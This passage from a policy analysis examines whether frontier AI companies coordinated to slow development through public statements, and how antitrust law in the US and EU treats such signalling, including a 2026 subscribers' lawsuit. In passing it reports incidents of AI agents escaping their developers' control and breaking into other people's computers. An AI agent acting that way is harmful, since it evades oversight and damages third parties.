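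He wanted a waiting period to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. He also wanted a rule against training or deploying a model above a given level of capability without matching safeguards, with a regulator setting the levels.

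Anthropic had also taken some steps alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

- It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then.
- It was trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.
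- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and said developers should pass each threshold of capability only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They added that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

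OpenAI and Anthropic agree on much but promote different standards. Amodei wants Congress to create a regulator with the power to stop a company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to measure perplexity, while Anthropic has said it prefers to test what models can do. The industry therefore has no focal point yet. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help by choosing one, if the developers accepted its choice.

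### Did anybody slow down?

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, in an investigation separate from the embedded evaluators' work. It published its conclusions on 5 November, during the debate about pacing. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that the company had made about two years of progress in one.

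METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was very unsure of this figure. METR gave a wider range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

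Amodei may have been sincere in calling for a slowdown. A chief executive who sees his company accelerating has more reason to call for one, and most of the year that METR measured came before his essay. But the company completed a training run in September or October, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months.

The later delay is also small in comparison. Even if it had stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, which it didn't, 46 weeks of work at 1.9 times the old rate would still have produced roughly 1.7 times the progress of a full year at the old rate. The 14-day wait is aimed more directly at the cause METR identified, but researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have more effect. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October, so its researchers would often have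 to work with a model one or two generations old.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his remark in a hostile account of his essay.

Outsiders cannot check the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, complains that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start and when it will really begin. The post still accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. According to Mowshowitz, the same prospectus said that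 the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company may have included this only out of legal caution, but it was warning investors not to treat the essay as a promise.

There is less sign of restraint at Google, even though Hassabis had supported the first essay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". His remark suggests that development at Google was speeding up too, though it is much weaker evidence than an outside investigation. Release dates are also a poor guide to the current pace, because Google must have trained those models earlier. Anthropic itself released new models ten days after the first essay and again on 9 November.

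### Which measures spread

If public signals spread cheap and visible measures but cannot solve a free-rider problem, rivals should copy the former and leave the latter alone. The record up to early December looks like this:

| Measure | First to act after July | Who followed | Cost of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that AI needs pacing | Anthropic's chief executive | Heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Almost none |
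| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, with narrower access | Some secrecy and staff time |
| Publishing perplexity | OpenAI | Microsoft | Rivals learn where the company stands |
| Interrupting or delaying training | OpenAI, in September | Anthropic, in November | Weeks of a lead measured in months |
| Waiting before using a new model in research | Anthropic | Nobody so far | Slower research |

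The first three rows fit the hypothesis well. The fourth fits less well because both leading companies gave up some training time within three months of each other, but neither presented this as a response to the other. OpenAI complained that it did not know what its rivals were doing, and Anthropic said it needed better security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Each also decided for itself when to resume.

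Part of Anthropic's delay may also have served its own interests. A company that protects its newest model from theft is protecting its most valuable property, so it could have good reason to wait six weeks even if no rival ever did. The delay would then be poor evidence that the company would give up a lead for everyone's safety.

It is too soon to conclude much from the last row, because Anthropic had announced its wait only days before. Rivals may still copy it, since waiting 14 days would delay them little. A 90-day wait would be a much better test of whether rivals follow a public signal.

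The companies might still be in an assurance game with a high threshold. Suppose a developer loses 8 by slowing down alone and gains 2 if all its rivals slow down too. It should slow down only if it is at least 80% sure that they all will. With three rivals deciding independently, it would need to be about 93% sure of each. No public statement is likely to create that much confidence, but evaluators inside every company could help. If the developer would instead prefer to race while its rivals slowed down, more confidence in them would only encourage it to race. As with the ten firms, a developer's statements won't show which of these preferences it has.

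Amodei seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

The companies might have acted much the same without any signal from one another, since they had all learned of the same frightening incidents. Altman was already talking about pacing in July, six weeks before Amodei's essay, and said in September that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. The breach probably gave him the motive. But he promised evaluators with "employee-like access" on the same day that Amodei used that phrase, so the essay evidently influenced what he offered. Brockman said that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security effort after the breach, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This pause looks like a response to the breach rather than to anyone's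 essay.

Expected laws explain some of the measures better than others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that California and New York already required developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither state required developers to host evaluators in their offices, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its four assessors the same week California sued it for losing control of AI agents. A company facing that lawsuit would have wanted independent assessors regardless of what Altman had promised in September.

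Investors could have encouraged or discouraged a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and a reputation for caution may have helped. But it also warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the second essay appeared, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

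Amodei's own explanation is reputation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. The threat of losing staff is plausible, since 1,200 people in the industry signed a letter about pacing. But this is ordinary competition for employees. Each company would gain by adopting the practice even if its rivals did not, so the practice could spread without coordination. Recruits can also see much more easily whether a company has evaluators than whether it has slowed its research.

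Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy works best only if Anthropic stays near the front, which makes others race harder too. Amodei admits the tension but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy.

### Do the calls serve the companies that make them?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made the charge in 2025. After the second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules only the best-funded developers could afford to follow would let those developers write the rules and exclude everyone else. He also asked who would control the officials who could shut a model down. In October, somebody had leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress,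 and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it.

Part of Amodei's answer is the design of his proposal. The rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. States could set stricter ones, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A firm seeking protection would normally ask for federal law to override stricter state rules and to shield companies that comply from liability. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas this argument is taking place in public, before an audience that largely distrusts the industry.

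The charge fits some proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments, like the accord's four layers, would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over a smaller company approaching the frontier. A waiting period or a ceiling on capability would hold back whoever was ahead and give followers time to catch up. An incumbent thinking only of its market share should therefore want audits without limits on speed or capability. Amodei has asked for both, but so far outsiders can see much more auditing than slowing down.

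## When public statements become an unlawful agreement

A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did too has to tell them so. The clearest way is to do it in public, naming a limit and asking them to match it. But competition law forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and a judge might treat such an exchange as an agreement. Six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, subscribers to four AI services sued the companies that run them, arguing that those companies had already made such an agreement.

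### What American courts look for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's advice on AI pacing, courts identify unreasonable restraints in two ways. An agreement that does nothing but fix prices or restrict output is illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend it by pointing to its good effects. For other agreements, courts use the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the damage, and any one of the companies may have to pay the full amount.

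Under either test, a plaintiff first has to prove that the companies agreed, though nobody needs to have written or even spoken the terms. In 1934 the manager of Interstate Circuit, a Texas cinema chain, sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He wanted them to stop later-run cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents in the evening or in a double bill. The distributors largely went along. Although no witness described a discussion among them, the Supreme Court held in 1939 that they had conspired. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

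A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the other seven, but all eight could gain by acting together. This resembled an assurance game, and the letter made the proposal common knowledge among them. The Court counted these features, which help a signal coordinate firms, as evidence of a conspiracy.

In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked to show films on first release, and every major distributor refused. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors. It said that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, even when each company knows what the others are doing. Each distributor could expect a bigger audience at the downtown cinemas, so it had a reason to refuse regardless of what the others did.

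*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to start. Customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted the head of one company, Qwest, as saying that competing in another company's territory might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the complaint because each company could easily have decided on its own to stay out of the others' territories. Plaintiffs must now allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just facts compatible with one, before they can demand a company's internal documents.

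The additional evidence, which lawyers call *plus factors*, includes private meetings, a sudden change of behaviour, and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. The last is present in every assurance game, which is a problem for anyone hoping to coordinate by public signal.

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much additional evidence courts should require. In 1962 Donald Turner argued that a company with few rivals can't help considering how they will react, so a court could not sensibly order it to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that such a company can choose to compete, and that raising its price in the hope that others will follow is an offer, which they accept by following. The courts have mostly agreed with Turner. Posner, by then a judge, ruled for four mobile phone companies in 2015, although a T-Mobile employee had called an increase in text-message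 prices "colusive" in an email. Posner thought the employee might have meant tacit collusion, which the Sherman Act does not forbid.

### Invitations that nobody accepts

If rivals ignore an offer to collude, there is no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It did so against two of the companies Harrington studied, Valassis in 2006 and U-Haul in 2010. The commission treated Valassis's offer on an earnings call as an offence in itself. In U-Haul's case, it also relied on the instructions the company's head had given his managers about contacting Budget.

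Both companies settled without admitting anything and accepted orders not to invite collusion, so no court has decided how far the FTC's section 5 power extends to public statements. Executives have to discuss competition with investors where rivals can hear, and punishing every such remark would leave shareholders less informed. Section 5 is also milder than the Sherman Act, because the FTC can order a company to stop but normally can't fine it for a first offence, and customers can't sue under it.

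Suppose the head of an AI company told investors that it would delay its next model by three months if Google did the same. The remark would take the same form as Valassis's offer. The company would say it was trying to prevent a disaster rather than raise prices, and the FTC would have to decide whether that made the invitation fair. The settled cases give little guidance because neither company in them had a comparable excuse.

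### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law reaches further because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers *concerted practices* as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competition, without reaching a full agreement. If a company learns a rival's plans and stays in the market, courts presume that it took those plans into account unless it can show otherwise. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a senior European Commission official confirmed in March that these rules let the Commission pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement.

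Public announcements are not automatically illegal. In 1993 the European Court of Justice held that wood pulp producers did not infringe the law merely by announcing their prices to customers every quarter, because no producer could tell from the announcements what the others would do.

The Commission was more suspicious of fourteen container shipping lines, including Maersk. The lines regularly announced price increases several weeks ahead, often giving only the size of the increase, and did not have to go through with them. Customers learned little from these announcements, but each line could see whether the others would follow before it risked losing cargo, as the airlines had done with their first ticket dates. In 2016 the lines promised that for three years they would publish only full prices, including the main surcharges, no more than 31 days ahead, and would not charge more than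 they had announced. The Commission accepted these commitments without finding that the lines had broken the law.

In January 2024 the European Commission searched the offices of several tyre makers, including Michelin, because it suspected that they had coordinated prices partly through public statements. Some of its evidence came from earnings calls. Michelin challenged the search, and in July 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the search order for one of the periods under investigation because it found the evidence for that period too weak, but upheld the rest. Public remarks can therefore help to justify a search in Europe. The court did not decide whether the tyre makers had colluded.

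AI developers have another reason to be careful in Europe, because Article 101 lists limiting "technical development" among the practices it forbids. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in private meetings, not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Developers who agreed to hold back more capable models would have a much better motive than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing to limit technical development.

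### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which many reports still call xAI) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarises the claim as an accusation that the companies restrained competition by "publicly agreeing" to slow down.

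The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They treat Amodei's essay from that day as a proposal, and the public endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July, when a statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The article says the leading companies signed it, but it was probably their employees' letter of that month, and employees who express an opinion don't usually commit their employers. If the plaintiffs can attribute the statement to the companies, it helps them considerably, because it amounts to saying that slowing down would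 hurt any company that did it alone. The same plus factor counted against the film distributors in 1939.

The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money if AI progresses more slowly than it would have under competition. They do not deny that AI is dangerous. They call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

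### How the companies might answer

The companies' best argument is probably that each made its own decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their own reasons for interrupting or delaying training and decided for themselves when to resume, while Google kept releasing models.

The statements of 12 September were also vague. Interstate's letter specified a price and a condition that any distributor could follow, but "we need to pace the frontier" gives no date, amount or limit. A judge may doubt that four companies can agree to slow down without settling what each will do. The endorsements are therefore harder to challenge in court, for the same reason that they were a poor signal.

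A California court will follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2025 that court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, on the East Coast, revived a similar suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the contrast leaves companies unsure how courts will assess such claims. But Mayer Brown thinks both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. On that reading, having spoken in public should help the AI companies, though none of the hotels had publicly called for higher room rates.

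The subscribers will also struggle to prove harm. Suppose a model comes out in March instead of January, and having it would have been worth an extra $5 a month to a subscriber. She has lost $10 and could recover three times that, which comes to $300 million for ten million subscribers. But she has to show that, without the agreement, the model would have been ready in January and better in ways she cared about. When the plaintiffs sued, the essay was six days old and could hardly have delayed anything yet. A court can forbid an agreement that only threatens harm, but METR later found that Anthropic had been speeding up, which makes even the threat harder to prove.

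Other plaintiffs have recently lost on similar points. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that a better search engine would otherwise have been available. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a suit in which Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. The judge rejected the state's reduced-innovation theory for lack of legal support and found most of the other harms too indirect. AI subscribers buy the product directly, so their connection to the companies is closer than Michigan's was to a missing solar industry. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that another judge has nonetheless dismissed the antitrust part of those users' suit.

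The companies can also argue that they were asking the government to act. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. The protection covers most of Amodei's request for help with his second step. It is less useful to Altman, who was willing to start without waiting for the government.

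Safety is the weakest legal defence, although it is the companies' whole reason for speaking. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, saying that Congress, not the courts, could exempt an industry for such reasons. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as a bare restriction of output.

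The companies would do better to claim that a slower pace was a necessary part of a legitimate joint project, such as testing one another's models, or that customers get a better product when agents don't break into other people's computers. A court could weigh these benefits under the rule of reason. Judges have reason to be careful about such claims. Carmakers also once cooperated in the public interest, through a joint project on pollution controls, but in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay the equipment, and they settled.

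The disputes reported so far in the subscribers' case have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. SpaceXAI therefore stays in the same case as the other three, but the decision doesn't settle whether four public statements can amount to an agreement.

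### The argument over a waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and wrote that the government should mediate discussions between developers, "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight notes that, beyond such conversations, he suggested coordinating on computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, each of which raises its own antitrust questions.

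Altman's reply that nobody needed to wait is correct for some measures. A company can admit evaluators without coordinating with competitors, as Holland & Knight agrees. It can also slow its own research. But if it will do so only when it knows that its rivals are doing the same, it needs some way to find out, and Altman's reply doesn't provide one.

Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He thought the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established ones cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and named no company. He has since become a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, which is considering how existing liability laws apply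 to developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The request also seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson's objection is much stronger against this than against a waiver for conversations. Talks limited to containing a rogue agent give companies little market power, but if companies could jointly decide when to release models, they could protect one another from competition for years. Congress could reduce that danger with an exemption that expired after a year, required a regulator to be present and did not cover prices.

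Official approval offers little protection without an act of Congress. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had been buying up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature would presumably not protect them if they used those meetings to agree on how fast to release models.

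Some lawyers think the companies can already do a good deal without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, with varying protection and oversight. The best-known routes stop short of a common limit:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual damage, not three times as much. Developers could use it to build shared tools for monitoring agents. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, which is just what pacing would do.
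- A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. This might cover a real slowdown, but only if the administration wanted one.

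The agencies have also been slow to give general advice. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. A research collaboration was usually safe from a challenge over lost innovation if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably have failed that test, but a joint project between two of them might have passed.

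The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. They had issued none by the summer, and none seems to have appeared by the end of November. Ferguson himself has complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark".

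### From the safest statement to the riskiest

Under American law, statements that would most reassure rivals tend to carry the most legal risk. The order below is approximate because the wording, the audience and the rivals' response can change how a court views a statement.

1. **Announcing one's own conduct.** An example is Anthropic's statement that it had moved a training run to January. A company may decide alone how fast to work, and it may explain why. The announcement is safest when the decision is final and doesn't depend on anybody else. A tentative plan that the company can drop if nobody follows looks more like the shipping lines' price increases.

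2. **Publishing a measurement.** OpenAI's perplexity scores tell customers and researchers something as well as rivals. Figures for existing models are safer than forecasts for unreleased ones, and publishing them is safer than sending them privately to competitors. The risk grows if the companies later adopt a common limit, because a plaintiff could then argue that they published the scores to check on one another.

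3. **Endorsing a standard.** A developer can say that models should pass certain tests before release, and the risk is fairly low if each company remains free to decide whether to use them. But AI Central points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can also influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Outsiders should therefore have a say in the standard. Asking a legislature to impose it is safer still, because the law protects lobbying.

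4. **Making restraint conditional on rivals.** "We will wait if they wait" is what players in an assurance game most need to hear, but it is also an invitation to collude. The FTC can act even if nobody accepts, and if the rivals do wait, a plaintiff can cite *Interstate Circuit*. A developer that says it would support a law binding everyone expresses much the same preference at far less risk.

5. **Agreeing a common limit.** If developers settled among themselves on a perplexity score that none would pass, a court could condemn the agreement per se, whatever they hoped to prevent. Holland & Knight suggests that they would be in a much better position if they invested jointly in safety research while each still set its own timetable. That would be lawful more often, but a developer that feared losing its lead would still not know whether its rivals meant to slow down.
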